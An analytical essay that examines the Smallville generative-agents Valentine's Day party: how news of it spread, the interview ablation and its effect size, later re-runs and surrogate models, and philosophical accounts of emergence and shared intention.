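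The drift in the agents' interests is suspicious because it ran so consistently towards agreement. Some drift would be normal, since people also pick up interests from their friends and the researchers wanted the agents to change with experience. The architecture can amplify the drift. Once Isabella has agreed to a reading, the conversation enters her memory stream and may later support a summary of her as someone who loves literature.

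The model's tendency to agree probably made every request about the party more likely to succeed. Maria agrees to help with the decorations, and Klaus "gladly accepts" when she invites him. A shy student who asks out a secret crush would normally run a real risk of rejection, but a model trained to be agreeable may hardly ever have written a refusal. An accepted invitation is therefore weak evidence that the guest weighed it against other things.

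Cooperation did not guarantee attendance, though, since four of the absent guests told the researchers they were interested. Park and colleagues also did not test their explanation, which would have required running the town with a model without this training. They suggest comparing different models in future work.

### What the run decided

The designers do not seem to have planned who would hear about the party or who would attend. No account of the seeds lists a guest. Who heard about the party depended on which agents met and what the model wrote when they talked. Tamara Taylor went two days without hearing about it, while Rajiv heard but stayed with his paintings instead of going.

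It is harder to say how much these details depended on chance. Even without a written guest list, the starting paragraphs could have made some inhabitants nearly certain to hear about the party and others very unlikely to. Running the simulation many times from the same paragraphs would help settle this. If the same people heard and came each time, the starting paragraphs would explain most of the result. Chance meetings and the model's varying replies would matter more if the guests changed from run to run.

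### What the ablation measured

Park and colleagues tested their agents with an ablation, which removes one component of a system to see what changes. The test compared answers to interview questions, so it does not show which components made the party possible. A reader of the abstract could easily think it does, because the result comes directly after the account of the party.

The researchers prepared 25 questions, including who was running for mayor and what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning. Four versions of the architecture answered for each agent. One had the full memory stream, one lacked reflections, one lacked reflections and plans, and one lacked the whole stream, including observations. Crowdworkers, hired online, provided a fifth set of answers by watching a replay of one agent's life and answering in its voice. The researchers meant these human answers as a check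 on basic competence, not as the best a human writer could do.

Another 100 people then each watched the replay of a randomly chosen agent, saw one question from each of five categories and ranked the five versions from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Xbox Live has used to rank players. A higher rating means a version tended to rank above the others.

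| Version | Rating | Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| No reflection | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 | 0.70 |

Removing components changed the agents' answers. Without her observations, Abigail Chen said she did not know Rajiv, though she had met him. Without reflections, Maria could not think of a birthday present for Wolfgang, though she had talked to him many times. With reflections, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition.

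All the differences between pairs of versions were statistically significant except the one between the two lowest-ranked, the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. The researchers' test treats the five sets of ranks as independent, although a rater can put only one version first. The differences are large enough that a more suitable test would very probably find them too. With no record of an agent's life, the model relied on its prior knowledge and did about as well as hired people who had watched that life. It was helped by some questions that can be answered without memories, such as what to do about a burning breakfast.

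### Why the ablation cannot explain the party

Park and colleagues removed the components only for the interviews. Every agent had already lived through the same two days with the full architecture, so an agent that answered without its reflections still had memories of days that those reflections had helped shape. The researchers chose this design because separate simulations would have diverged, making the answers hard to compare. They add that it probably understates the differences between the versions. Under this design, the town never ran without reflection or planning, so there is no party from a reduced version to compare with the original.

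One of the five memory questions in the interviews was whether there had been a Valentine's Day party. Each rater saw one question from that category, so about 20 of the 100 would have ranked answers to the party question. They were judging how believable an answer sounded, which has little to do with whether the agent had gone to the party.

Planning seems to have mattered much more to attendance at the party than to the agents' interview ratings. Removing plans from agents that already lacked reflections lowered the rating by only 1.24 points, the smallest step in the table. Removing reflections had lowered it by 3.01 points, and removing observations lowered it by another 4.43. Yet interviews with the absent guests suggest that they missed the party mainly because they hadn't added it to their plans.

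The 1.24 points don't cleanly measure the effect of planning, because the researchers never removed plans while leaving reflections in place. A believable character may also be less likely to attend the party. Rajiv's excuse about his show fits a painter very well, and a more accurate portrayal of him might have kept him at home more reliably.

The party needed some form of memory, because an agent with no memory of a conversation could not repeat an invitation later or act on it the next day. This follows from how the software works and doesn't require a re-run to confirm. To find out whether the party also needed reflection and planning, the researchers would have had to run the town several times with each component missing and count how many agents heard about the party and how many came. Each run would have cost thousands of dollars in 2023.

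### An effect size of eight

Park and colleagues summarise the ablation with an effect size of 8.16 between the full architecture and the version with no memory, reflection or planning. They call this eight standard deviations. The measure they use, Cohen's d, normally divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual results:

d = (average of A − average of B) / standard deviation

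For example, if two groups differ in average height by 10 centimetres and the standard deviation within each group is 5 centimetres, d is 2 and the groups overlap a little. At a d of 8, they would hardly overlap at all.

The sigma in the ratings table instead measures the uncertainty in TrueSkill's estimate of a version's rating, not how much the raters disagreed or how much the answers varied. More rankings generally reduce that uncertainty. If only ten people had ranked the same answers, sigma would have been larger and the effect size smaller.

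The published d of 8.16 is also hard to reproduce. The two ratings differ by 8.68. The usual formula divides this difference by the square root of the average of the two squared sigmas, which is about 0.71, giving a d of about 12.2. Dividing by the square root of the sum of the squared sigmas instead gives 8.64.

The ratings themselves allow a more useful comparison. TrueSkill has a separate quantity, beta, for how much a player's performance varies from one contest to the next. It estimates the chance that one version beats another as

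chance that A beats B = Φ((rating A − rating B) / √(2 × beta² + sigma A² + sigma B²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. The standard setting for beta is 25/6, or about 4.17. Park and colleagues do not state their setting, but the five ratings average 25.3, close to the standard starting value of 25, so they may well have kept the defaults.

In that case, the full architecture would beat the version with no memory in about 93 per cent of comparisons, and the version without reflection in about 69 per cent. The larger difference is about twice beta, which is a big effect, but the version with no memory would still win about 7 comparisons in 100. If the effect size were 8.16 relative to the ordinary spread of results, that version would win fewer than one comparison in a hundred million.

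## Has the party been reproduced?

The party has been reproduced, though not with the exact program that Park and colleagues ran. In the closest re-run, Isabella held the party three times and drew eight, six and eight guests, compared with five in the original. Other attempts at similar events have failed. In one simulation built on the Smallville map, no one came to Isabella's event because she hadn't told anyone about it.

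### What counts as a replication

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a second run will not repeat the first one conversation by conversation. But the same pattern could recur, in which only the host knows of the party at the start, the news spreads through conversation, and some of the agents who hear it are in the right building at the right hour. To test this, researchers have to count both who heard and who came, because more than half of the agents who heard about the original party did not come.

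The strictest test would repeat the two days many times with the original program, seeds and model. Nobody seems to have published such a series. The follow-up work consists of re-runs, versions of the software that use the language model less, and surrogate models. A re-run simulates the two days again, usually with a newer model and altered prompts. The versions that use the language model less replace some of its work with stored results, and their makers check that the town still behaves as before. A surrogate model replaces the agents with a simple statistical rule fitted to a language model's decisions. It can reproduce the totals, but it can't show that Smallville's agents would hold the party again, because it doesn't contain them.

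### Three more parties

Soyeon Choi, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and three colleagues carried out the re-run in *Infected Smallville*. They were studying the "behavioral immune system", people's tendency to avoid company when they notice a risk of infection. They used the party to measure how sociable the town was. They kept the map and the 25 agents but used GPT-4.1-mini, a much newer model.

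They also changed the program so that the model had to give every answer in a fixed format, called structured output. Without it, many answers were unusable, and the program fell back on a default action such as a visit to the park. They had the model reason step by step before almost every answer, which made the simulation slower and more expensive but improved the results.

Their third change affected who talked to whom. In the original program, the model answered true or false when an agent had the chance to start a conversation, and small differences in the prompt could flip the answer. In the re-run, the model gives a score from 0 to 10, and the program divides it by 10 to get a probability, so a score of 6 gives a 60 per cent chance of a conversation.

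The prompt for planning the next day may have mattered even more to attendance. It includes a note of the agent's plans for tomorrow and instructs the model to give the exact date, time and place of anything scheduled. The published description of the original architecture has no such note. One could have helped the four absentees in the original simulation who expressed interest but had made no plan to come.

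The researchers simulated 13 February three times. At 11:59 p.m. they split each run into two versions of the next day. In one version every agent read a newspaper article about swine flu before going to bed, and in the other the agents went straight to planning. The first run also had a third version, with an article about diabetes.

| Run | News on the night of the 13th | Knew of the party at 4:55 p.m. | In the cafe between 5 and 7 p.m. |
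|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 13 | 8 |
| 1 | Diabetes | 13 | 7 |
| 1 | Swine flu | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | None | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | Swine flu | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | None | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | Swine flu | 11 | 1 |

Without the news, the party took place on time in all three runs, and guests stayed an average of 80 of its 120 minutes.

The attendance figures are slightly generous because they count every agent in the cafe during those two hours except Isabella, including any who came only for coffee. In the second run with flu news, Isabella had called off the party, but two agents still visited the cafe for other reasons. At least as many might visit on a normal evening, when flu isn't keeping people at home. But even if two guests at each party were ordinary customers, four to six would remain, close to the original five.

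### Largely the same guests

The re-run also helps show how far the starting paragraphs determined who came, which a single run could not settle. Ayesha Khan, Giorgio Rossi, Klaus Mueller, Maria Lopez and Sam Moore attended all three parties held without any news. Eddy Lin attended two, and five other agents attended one each.

This is far more overlap than chance would produce. If each party had drawn its guests at random from the 24 agents other than Isabella, the expected number attending all three would be

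24 × (8/24) × (6/24) × (8/24) = 0.67

If the same dozen agents had heard the news each time and then decided at random, the expected number would be 12 × (8/12) × (6/12) × (8/12), or about 2.7. That is still well below five, so something about these agents made them likely guests before the simulation started.

Knowing Isabella beforehand does not explain why the five regular guests came. Choi and colleagues' chart of who knew whom on the morning of 13 February lists nine acquaintances for her. These include only two of the regular guests, Giorgio and Maria, along with Arthur Burton, Hailey Johnson and Tamara Taylor, who never came. The regular guests may have had routines that took them to the cafe, or known somebody who went there, but the researchers did not trace this.

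In the first run, most of the guest list seems to have been settled by midnight on 13 February. Eight agents came when there was no news, and the same eight except Klaus came in the diabetes version. In the second run, more depended on what happened on the 14th. Its two versions share the same 13 February, and only eight agents knew of the party in the flu version, so at most eight can have heard by the end of the 13th. Twelve knew in the other version, so at least four of them must have heard on the 14th.

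The details varied. Maria helped decorate in the original, whereas Isabella planned for Sam and Klaus to help in the first re-run and only Sam in the second. This is mildly reassuring because GPT-4.1-mini's training text may have included accounts of the original party, in which case the model could have produced parts of the story without the conversations. Renaming the characters and changing the party's occasion would be a better check.

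### The flu and the two postponements

The alarming flu article reported that a quarter of hospitalised patients had needed intensive care, that 7 per cent of those had died, and that people without symptoms could be infectious. The prompt added that the news reminded the agent of a few neighbours who had seemed unwell lately, then had the model explain how the news might affect the agent's social life. All 25 agents received this prompt, so news of the flu, unlike the invitation, did not have to spread by conversation.

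In the first run, the party went ahead and one guest came, Carmen Ortiz. Maria, Giorgio and Sam told the researchers that they had helped prepare for it but stayed away because of the flu.

Isabella postponed the party in the other two runs. The model wrote her status for the 14th the night before, and it already described the party as postponed. In the second run, she planned to close the cafe at two o'clock, visit a health clinic for advice and reopen at half past three. In the third, she planned to spend the day at the counter telling regular customers about the postponement. She told Eddy when he came in at about half past two, and he asked her to let him know if there was a new date. Sam had not heard and came for the party, so Isabella told him when he arrived. The agents had no telephones or internet, so news of the postponement had to spread in person, as the invitations had.

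News of the flu reduced attendance much more than awareness of the party. Average attendance fell from 7.3 guests to 1.3, while the average number of agents who knew of the party fell from 12.7 to 10.7. Attendance was lower by seven, four and seven guests in the three pairs of runs. A standard calculation for paired results puts the average reduction between 1.7 and 10.3 guests. That range is wide because there are only three pairs, but it excludes zero.

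In the diabetes version, a frightening article about health did not empty the cafe. The article closely follows the text of the flu article, with a similar number of people in hospital and a similar death rate, but diabetes is not infectious. Isabella planned to use the party to raise awareness of the disease. Choi and colleagues ran this version only once, and they do not state whether its prompt mentioned unwell neighbours, as the flu prompt did. The flu's effect could therefore come partly from that mention rather than the article.

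The agents' own explanations are less reliable than the counts. According to the attendance list for the second run with flu news, Klaus and Latoya Williams were in the cafe between five and seven. But Klaus said he had focused on his research at home, and Latoya said she had spent the evening at a community meeting. The researchers nevertheless report that the interviews matched what the agents did.

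The flu results are useful for a replication because they show that the party could fail. If Isabella had held it and filled the cafe no matter what the agents had read, we would have learned more about the program or the model than about the agents' circumstances.

### How far five guests out of twelve can vary

The original and the re-run both leave Isabella out of the attendance figures, but their counts of who knew about the party are harder to compare. In the original, twelve agents besides Isabella had heard about it. Choi and colleagues searched the agents' memories and do not state whether they included hers. She knew about her own party, so their counts of 13, 12 and 13 probably include her, which would leave 12, 11 and 12 others. They also counted five minutes before the party, while Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of the second day, so the original count could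 include agents who heard during or after the party.

On this reading, 67, 55 and 67 per cent of the agents who had heard about the party came, compared with 42 per cent in the original. If the counts leave Isabella out, the shares are 62, 50 and 62 per cent. Either way the re-run looks more successful, but the original was a single party with twelve possible guests, so chance could explain much of the difference.

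A Wilson interval shows how much room. It contains the underlying probabilities of attending that would make the observed result unsurprising. With n possible guests, an observed share p, and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

In the original run, five of the twelve agents who had heard about the party came, or 41.7 per cent. That result is consistent with anything from about a 19 to a 68 per cent chance that an agent who had heard would come, or an average of roughly two to eight guests.

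The attendance rates in all three re-runs fall inside this interval. Excluding Isabella, their combined attendance is 22 out of 35, or 63 per cent. If that were the true chance of attending, five or fewer of twelve agents would still come in about one run in nine. The newer model and the more careful planning prompt may well have improved attendance, but these figures are not enough to establish that.

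The formula assumes that the guests decided independently, but Maria asked Klaus to go with her. Counting them as a single decision gives four out of eleven, with an interval of 15 to 65 per cent, so this one pair makes little difference.

A bigger problem is that all the guests had the same host, and the same model generated their decisions. If Isabella had been vague about the time in every conversation, many guests might have stayed away for the same reason, and a calculation based on one run can't allow for that. The re-runs are somewhat reassuring, because attendance of eight, six and eight varies no more than we would expect if guests decided independently, but three parties are too few to rule out an occasional party with very low attendance.

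### Hosts who did not get the word out

Other researchers have tested the invitation step directly. In *A Visualized Framework for Event Cooperation with Generative Agents*, Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025) modified the Smallville architecture and used it for eight events, including a friends' dinner, a philosophy lecture and a comedy night. Each event had three to six agents and two versions: a basic one in which every participant knew about the event from the start, and a hard one in which only the host knew and had to invite the others, as Isabella did.

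The agents ran on GPT-4o, and a smaller model scored them from 1 to 10. Their average score fell from 7.44 in the basic version to 5.08 in the hard one. The score for being in the right place fell from 8.69 to 4.50, and the score for fulfilling one's role fell from 7.04 to 3.21. The score for keeping to the agents' daily requirements rose slightly, from 7.87 to 8.07, so the agents seem to have carried on sensibly with their own days even though the event went badly.

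Tian and colleagues don't report how many guests came, so their scores can't be compared with Smallville's five out of twelve. Their world was also more demanding, because agents walked at a limited speed and had to collect the objects they needed before starting an activity. But every event had both versions, so these demands can't explain the whole difference between the versions.

All five of these researchers later worked on a second project, which came closer to Isabella's party. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe an event in which Isabella has to host a coffee tasting at her cafe at 3 p.m. on 14 February. The other agents have to find out the details. At first, no one came. Isabella had kept to herself on the 13th and invited nobody, while another agent had made up details and spread them.

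The researchers do not name the model behind this episode, but it was probably Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, which they use in the analysis just before it. They then trained the model on human choices. Over four weeks, eight software engineers guided some of the agents through 30 other events. At each step, an engineer saw three possible outputs, such as plans or lines of dialogue, and picked the most sensible one or wrote a better one. The researchers trained the model to imitate the chosen outputs and then to prefer them over the rejected ones.

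After training, Isabella spread the news herself, the agents she met passed it on, and most of the participants came. Across the test events, the share of time that agents spent coordinating rose from 8 to 36 per cent, and the share spent taking part from 2 to 13 per cent. Gao and colleagues present the coffee tasting as an illustration, so it shows how such an event can fail but not how often.

This failure does not contradict the original result. The coffee tasting involved at most eight agents, so there were fewer people to meet and fewer chances to pass on the news. The guests had an easier task than those in Smallville in one respect, because every agent started with an explicit goal connected to the event, but this did not help when the host never mentioned the tasting.

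Gao's team also tested whether poor importance ratings, which can keep an invitation out of the prompt, were the cause. The engineers agreed with the model's first choice of rating only 29 per cent of the time, slightly less than the third expected from guessing among three options. Yet improving the ratings alone changed the agents' scores by only −0.17 to +0.22 on a five-point scale, while training the model to imitate all the chosen outputs raised the scores by 0.23 to 1.14 points. Finding the right memory evidently isn't enough if the model then writes a poor plan or doesn't start a conversation.

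Controlled simulations in a paper from the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also suggest that generative agents spread little information, true or false, without deliberate encouragement. The paper describes "contextual eavesdropping", in which the simulation software accidentally gives an agent private information. An agent could then know about a party that no one had mentioned to it, so counting the agents who know can overstate how far the news spread by conversation. In the original run, the researchers guarded against this by finding the conversation in which each agent had heard about the party.

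Isabella may have had encouragement of this kind in the successful re-run. In the third run without flu news, her status for 14 February included inviting customers and friends in person and encouraging them to come. The model wrote that status during the simulation, but the text used to generate her actions on the day of the party therefore included an instruction to keep inviting people.

### The same town for less money

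Yu and colleagues tried to make the town cheaper without changing how it behaved. They kept gpt-3.5-turbo and reduced its work in two ways.

One method was to reuse the actions stored for earlier plans. When Klaus has a plan such as waking up and completing his morning routine, the program compares its meaning with the meanings of plans it has already broken down into actions. If the cosine similarity to one of them is above 0.97, and the objects that plan needs are present and in the right state, Klaus repeats the stored actions. Otherwise the model generates new ones, and the program stores them.

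Yu's team also shortened the memories used in conversations. In the original program, each conversation draws on 30 to 45 memories, which take up about 2,000 tokens of the prompt. The team replaced them with a summary of about 100 tokens and a few keywords on how the speakers are related and feel about each other. The keywords also stopped Klaus from occasionally mistaking Isabella for a fellow student.

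With 25 agents, the two changes cut a two-day simulation from 25.4 million tokens to 10.9 million, or 42.7 per cent of the original, compared with 31.1 per cent in the three-agent town. The saving is smaller in the larger town because its agents meet more often, and the researchers left reactions and reflections unchanged. The comparison starts after earlier runs have filled the store of plans, so it leaves out the tokens used to fill it.

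In repeated runs of the cheaper version, between 12 and 17 agents knew about the party by the end, and between 4 and 12 knew that Sam was running for mayor. The figures given for the original program are 13 and 8. These match the totals published in 2023 if Isabella and Sam are counted, so Yu's team may have taken them from that paper rather than from their own runs. Excluding Isabella, the host, 11 to 16 agents heard about the party in the cheaper version, compared with 12 in the original.

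This supports a partial replication. News of the party spread through conversation about as far with shortened memories as it had with full ones, but Yu and colleagues do not report how many agents came. Attendance depends on plans, which the other half of their method might have affected. A guest with a stored routine for the evening might have repeated it, or might have made a new plan and gone to the party.

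Yu's team also argue that a large enough store could eventually cover everything agents do in a fixed environment, because the agents in their three-agent town had a limited range of activities. The regular guests in *Infected Smallville* fit this view quite well. The postponements show that it depends heavily on the environment staying fixed, since one newspaper article was enough to produce behaviour that a store of ordinary days would not contain.

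### Two rules and a network

If the totals depend mainly on who meets whom, it may be possible to reproduce them without the agents. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tries this for Smallville and several other simulations. Itkin had the language model DeepSeek decide whether an agent would pass the invitation on to others and whether it would attend, then fitted a simple rule to each kind of decision.

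Both rules are logistic, which means that they turn a score into a probability between 0 and 1. The rule for passing on the news has the general form

chance of telling = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × strength of tie))

where a and b are numbers fitted to DeepSeek's answers. A positive b makes an agent more likely to tell a close friend than a distant acquaintance. Itkin placed 25 points in a network, gave one of them the news, and let these rules run for two simulated days. The points have no personalities, conversations or reflections, and all they remember is whether they have heard.

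When each agent knew about six others, an average of 11.4 of the 25 agents heard about the party and 4.5 attended. Itkin compares the 11.4 with the published 13, which includes the host, Isabella, so his figure presumably includes the host too. That would leave 10.4 others, compared with twelve in the original. When everyone could talk to everyone, all 25 heard. He concludes that the limited spread of the news depends on agents talking only to the people around them.

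The match is weaker than it looks because it depends on an assumed number of acquaintances per agent. With four acquaintances each, only about 7 agents heard about the party, and with ten each, about 19 did. Itkin did not have Smallville's actual network and describes his reproduction as semi-quantitative.

The evidence on that network doesn't settle how many acquaintances agents had on average. The figures Park and colleagues give for the start of their run imply an average of four, which would make the surrogate's result far too low. The chart in *Infected Smallville* averages about seven and a half, which would make the result slightly too high, at roughly 14 by interpolation. By the end of the original run the average had risen to nearly 18, which would make the result far too high. No fixed number is quite right, because the network grew while the news was spreading.

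Itkin also registered his predictions in advance, but he saved them to his own repository together with the results, so the record can't show which came first, as he acknowledges. He admits in another of his tests that DeepSeek's training data may have included descriptions of the simulations he used. It may also have included descriptions of Smallville, which could have influenced the model's decisions about it.

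Despite the surrogate's weaknesses, its two simple rules produce similar totals on a network of moderate size, with about a dozen agents hearing about the party and about five coming. The totals are therefore poor evidence that the agents needed reflections, detailed memories or any understanding of one another. Itkin's rules replace the repeated use of a language model during the simulation, but they still depend on a model's judgement of how people respond to an invitation, because he took them from DeepSeek's answers.

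Rich agents matter more for questions about who came and why. Itkin's rules could not have produced Maria's invitation to Klaus, or Isabella's decision to call off the party and tell Eddy at the counter. They could account for the flu only if someone prompted DeepSeek again with the news and refitted the rules. Under the original rules, about as many guests would have come during the epidemic as on any other evening.

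## Was the party a goal of the town or of one agent?

The party was emergent in a modest sense, but the evidence suggests that it was Isabella's goal rather than the town's. An outcome can emerge from a group without being the group's goal, as when many drivers' decisions produce a traffic jam that none of them wants. A group can also pursue a goal that isn't emergent, such as one that a committee's chair wrote down in full beforehand.

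### Two meanings of "emergent"

Park and colleagues call the social behaviours in Smallville "emergent rather than pre-programmed", meaning that nobody wrote them into the software. They measure coordination by counting the agents who came to the party at the right time and place after hearing about it. An agent can be counted without adjusting to what any other guest is doing.

Text from a language model easily qualifies as "not pre-programmed", and so do routine events such as John Lin's breakfast. Philosophers define emergence more strictly. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers systems made of many small parts, with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. A state of the whole system is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rule and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation", which means working through the moments in order because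 no formula gives the answer sooner.

Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some patterns are easy to predict however long the game runs, such as the glider, a group of five living cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, scatters debris and gliders across the grid, and the only way Bedau knows to find out whether it grows forever is to run it.

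In Smallville, the parts are the agents and objects, and the rule is the program plus the language model. The external conditions include the map and the 25 starting paragraphs. The model can answer the same prompt in different ways, but Bedau's definition allows for chance by counting each accidental effect as another external condition. Nobody has a formula that predicts what 25 agents will tell each other over two days, so the number who heard about the party is very probably weakly emergent.

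Almost any other fact about the whole town, such as how many agents were indoors at three o'clock, also counts as weakly emergent. Bedau accepts this and thinks that weak emergence is common in all complex systems. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, adds a requirement that the system's states be algorithmically compressible, meaning that a description shorter than the full list of details can reproduce them. The exact position of every agent at three o'clock would be hard to compress. The spread of news is easier, and Itkin's surrogate model is a rough compression of it, though he still had to run the model.

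Bedau contrasts this with strong emergence, in which the whole has a power over its parts that does not come from the parts. He finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little use for it in science. Nothing in Smallville requires strong emergence, because any influence the party had on an agent came through text that the program put in that agent's prompts.

### The news, the date and the arrival

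The spread of news about the party is the strongest candidate for emergent behavior. The news started in one agent's memory stream and ended up in thirteen, and nobody had specified which agents would hear it. Each step required two agents to meet and talk.

Maria's invitation to Klaus has a weaker claim to being emergent. Anyone who had read that Maria had a crush on Klaus, and that a close friend of hers was planning a Valentine's Day party, could have guessed that she might invite him. A strict reader might still count the invitation, because guessing an outcome is different from deriving it, and Bedau's definition does not depend on whether anyone is surprised. But the invitation involved only two agents, and Maria already had the motive when the run began. During the run, she still had to hear about the party and then meet Klaus.

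The joint arrival is partly emergent. The run determined that five guests came, and which five, but Isabella's seed set the place and the hour. A posted opening time brings customers to a shop together in the same way.

### A plan that began with a prompt

According to Stanford HAI, the researchers "suggested to one character that she plan a Valentine's party". One could object that a plan started this way cannot be emergent.

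The objection is right about the intention. None of the 25 agents thought of having a party, and nothing in the run suggests that any of them would have. But the objection doesn't apply to what happened next. Every simulation needs a starting state, including the Game of Life, where somebody has to place the first cells. A seed rules out emergence only for what it already contains, which here was the intention to hold a party, its hours and its location at the cafe.

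Park was not surprised by the group result. "If you create believable individual agents, collectively they should also behave like humans," he told Stanford HAI, comparing what happened to a row of dominoes. His lack of surprise is compatible with weak emergence, but the inference from individuals to groups is doubtful. In Schelling's model, for example, residents' mild preferences produce a sharply divided town that few of them would have chosen. Park could answer that human towns also divide this way.

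Tian and colleagues' events fit his view less well, because they went badly when only the host knew of them at the start, even though the agents kept to their own daily requirements. This suggests that a town can fail to hold a party even when each agent has a sensible day.

The comparison with dominoes also suggests an answer about goals. Whoever pushes the first domino may have a goal, but the row does not.

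### What a shared intention would require

People who act together usually have something in common beyond being in the same place. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Strangers on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to one another to avoid colliding, but they are not walking together. Bratman then tries to build shared intention out of the plans of individuals. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

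1. each intends that the two of them travel there together;
2. each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, so neither can simply throw the other into the boot of a car;
3. each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way;
4. each will keep the intention, other things being equal, only as long as the other does;
5. all of this is largely in the open between them.

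Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a group that fails one of them might still share an intention in some other way. He also allows the more complicated parts to be implicit, as long as people are disposed to act accordingly.

The party was not a goal of the town as a whole, because twelve of the 25 agents had never heard of it and so could not have intended that anyone hold it. The largest group that could plausibly have shared the goal is Isabella and the five guests who came. Park and colleagues' report is compatible with each of these six separately intending to be at the cafe at five. If so, they acted together only in the weak sense that Bratman uses in his first condition, in which passengers who happen to be on the same plane to Boston also travel there together. To share the goal in a stronger sense, each guest would have to intend that the group have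 its party, partly by way of the others' intentions, and Park and colleagues print no plan of this kind.

Some of the agents who had heard about the party fell short of an ordinary individual intention to go. In Bratman's account, intending something puts a person under pressure to find the means. Someone who intends to visit his sister in Boston next month, for example, has to get a ticket. The four absentees who expressed interest in the party had made no plan to go. Tom Moreno knew what he wanted to discuss with Isabella at the party but was not sure that there was one.

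Like people in Bratman's account, the agents start with a rough plan and fill in the details later. But Bratman also expects plans to be fairly stable, and the agents' plans can change with every reaction.

Pairs of agents fit his conditions better. Isabella asked Maria to help decorate, Maria agreed, and each knew what the other was doing. Maria and Klaus also agreed to go to the party together. It is unknown whether either would have dropped the plan if the other had, since each had another reason to go.

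Another philosopher, John Searle, thinks that acting together requires a special kind of intention, which he calls a we-intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses an example in which people run to a shelter, either for their own separate reasons or as part of a performance. The two scenes could look identical from outside, but in the performance, each person's "I am running to the shelter" depends on a thought about what "we" are doing.

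The word "we" in the agents' text is poor evidence of a shared goal. John Lin told a user posing as a reporter that he, Yuriko and Tom had "all agreed to vote for" Sam, but in another conversation that Park and colleagues print, Tom tells Isabella that he dislikes Sam and considers him out of touch. Tom may have changed his mind, or the two exchanges may come from different runs. The second flu run in *Infected Smallville* provides a clearer case. Sam told the interviewer afterwards that "we postponed the event", but the model had written the postponement into Isabella's status the night before, in response to a prompt about her alone.

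### What a group agent would require

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it has beliefs and goals of its own, can act on them, and keeps them reasonably consistent. Staying consistent is harder than it seems. Suppose, as an invented example, that three organisers will hold a party only if it is safe and enough people will come.

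| Organiser | Is it safe? | Will enough people come? | Hold the party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maria | Yes | No | No |
| Sam | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each organiser is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects what follows from them. To avoid this, the three could vote only on the two conditions and hold the party if both pass. The group would then hold a party that two of them oppose. List and Pettit think that a group that settles its views in this way can have a view that is not simply the sum of its members' views.

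For Smallville to be a group agent, the 25 agents would need some such procedure, perhaps a meeting or a committee whose decisions they all acted on. The published architecture has none. Each agent's goals are in its own memory stream, and the server holds none for the town. The agents could in principle set up a committee by talking, and the closest they came was the meeting about the party that Isabella planned with Maria in the first flu run. Even if the two met and made decisions, they would only be a small organising committee, and the town would still not be a group agent.

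### Treating the town as if it had a goal

Daniel Dennett's test is less demanding. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that it makes sense to treat something as having beliefs and desires if doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. For example, a chess player can predict that a computer will protect its queen without knowing its code. The town would pass this test if "the town wants a party" predicted what the agents do better than a description of each agent did, even if they never voted or formed a shared intention.

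In the original run, Isabella's goal is enough to explain the party. She wanted to hold one, and agents who heard about it sometimes came. This accounts for the invitations, the decorating and the guests, as well as agents like Tamara Taylor, who never heard about it. If anything, had the party been a goal of the town, more than five of the twelve agents who knew about it should have come.

Park and colleagues write in a footnote that the agents' behaviours "do not imply genuine agency", so they would not want readers to take talk of the agents' goals literally. If they are right, no group of these agents can share an intention in Bratman's or Searle's sense, because both accounts start from individuals who really intend things. The footnote is less of an obstacle for Dennett, who asks only whether ascribing goals helps predict behaviour, or for List and Pettit, who define agency mainly by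 the role that beliefs and goals play. The researchers did not test for agency, so the footnote is a caution about wording rather than a finding.

The remaining practical question is whether the agents behave as a group with a goal would. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) mentions a definition from machine learning in which agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For a group, the test is whether the members would find another way to hold the party if the usual way stopped working.

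### Help from the guests

The case for a collective goal rests on what agents other than Isabella did. Maria helped to decorate the cafe and invited Klaus to the party, although Isabella had already invited him. Other agents proposed additions to the programme, and Isabella rarely refused, so the plan was no longer entirely hers. Bratman would expect this behaviour from people who share an intention. For example, if two people intend to travel together and one needs help with the luggage, the other is under some pressure to help.

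In the first flu run in *Infected Smallville*, three agents helped to prepare the party and then stayed away. Maria said that she had worn a mask while she worked, and Giorgio said that he had coordinated safety measures with others. Helping with a party they would not enjoy themselves could be a sign of commitment to it. In the third run, Wolfgang, a guest, said that he had been reminding people at the cafe about the postponement, which was part of the host's job.

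People often help with a plan without sharing its goal. Someone who helps a friend carry a sofa upstairs may not care where it ends up. Maria started working on the decorations because Isabella asked her to, and the model's training makes agents likely to agree to requests.

Agents can also pass on news without sharing a goal. News of Sam's campaign spread by conversation, as news of the party did, and some of the agents who discussed it remained undecided. Its spread doesn't show that the town had the goal of electing him.

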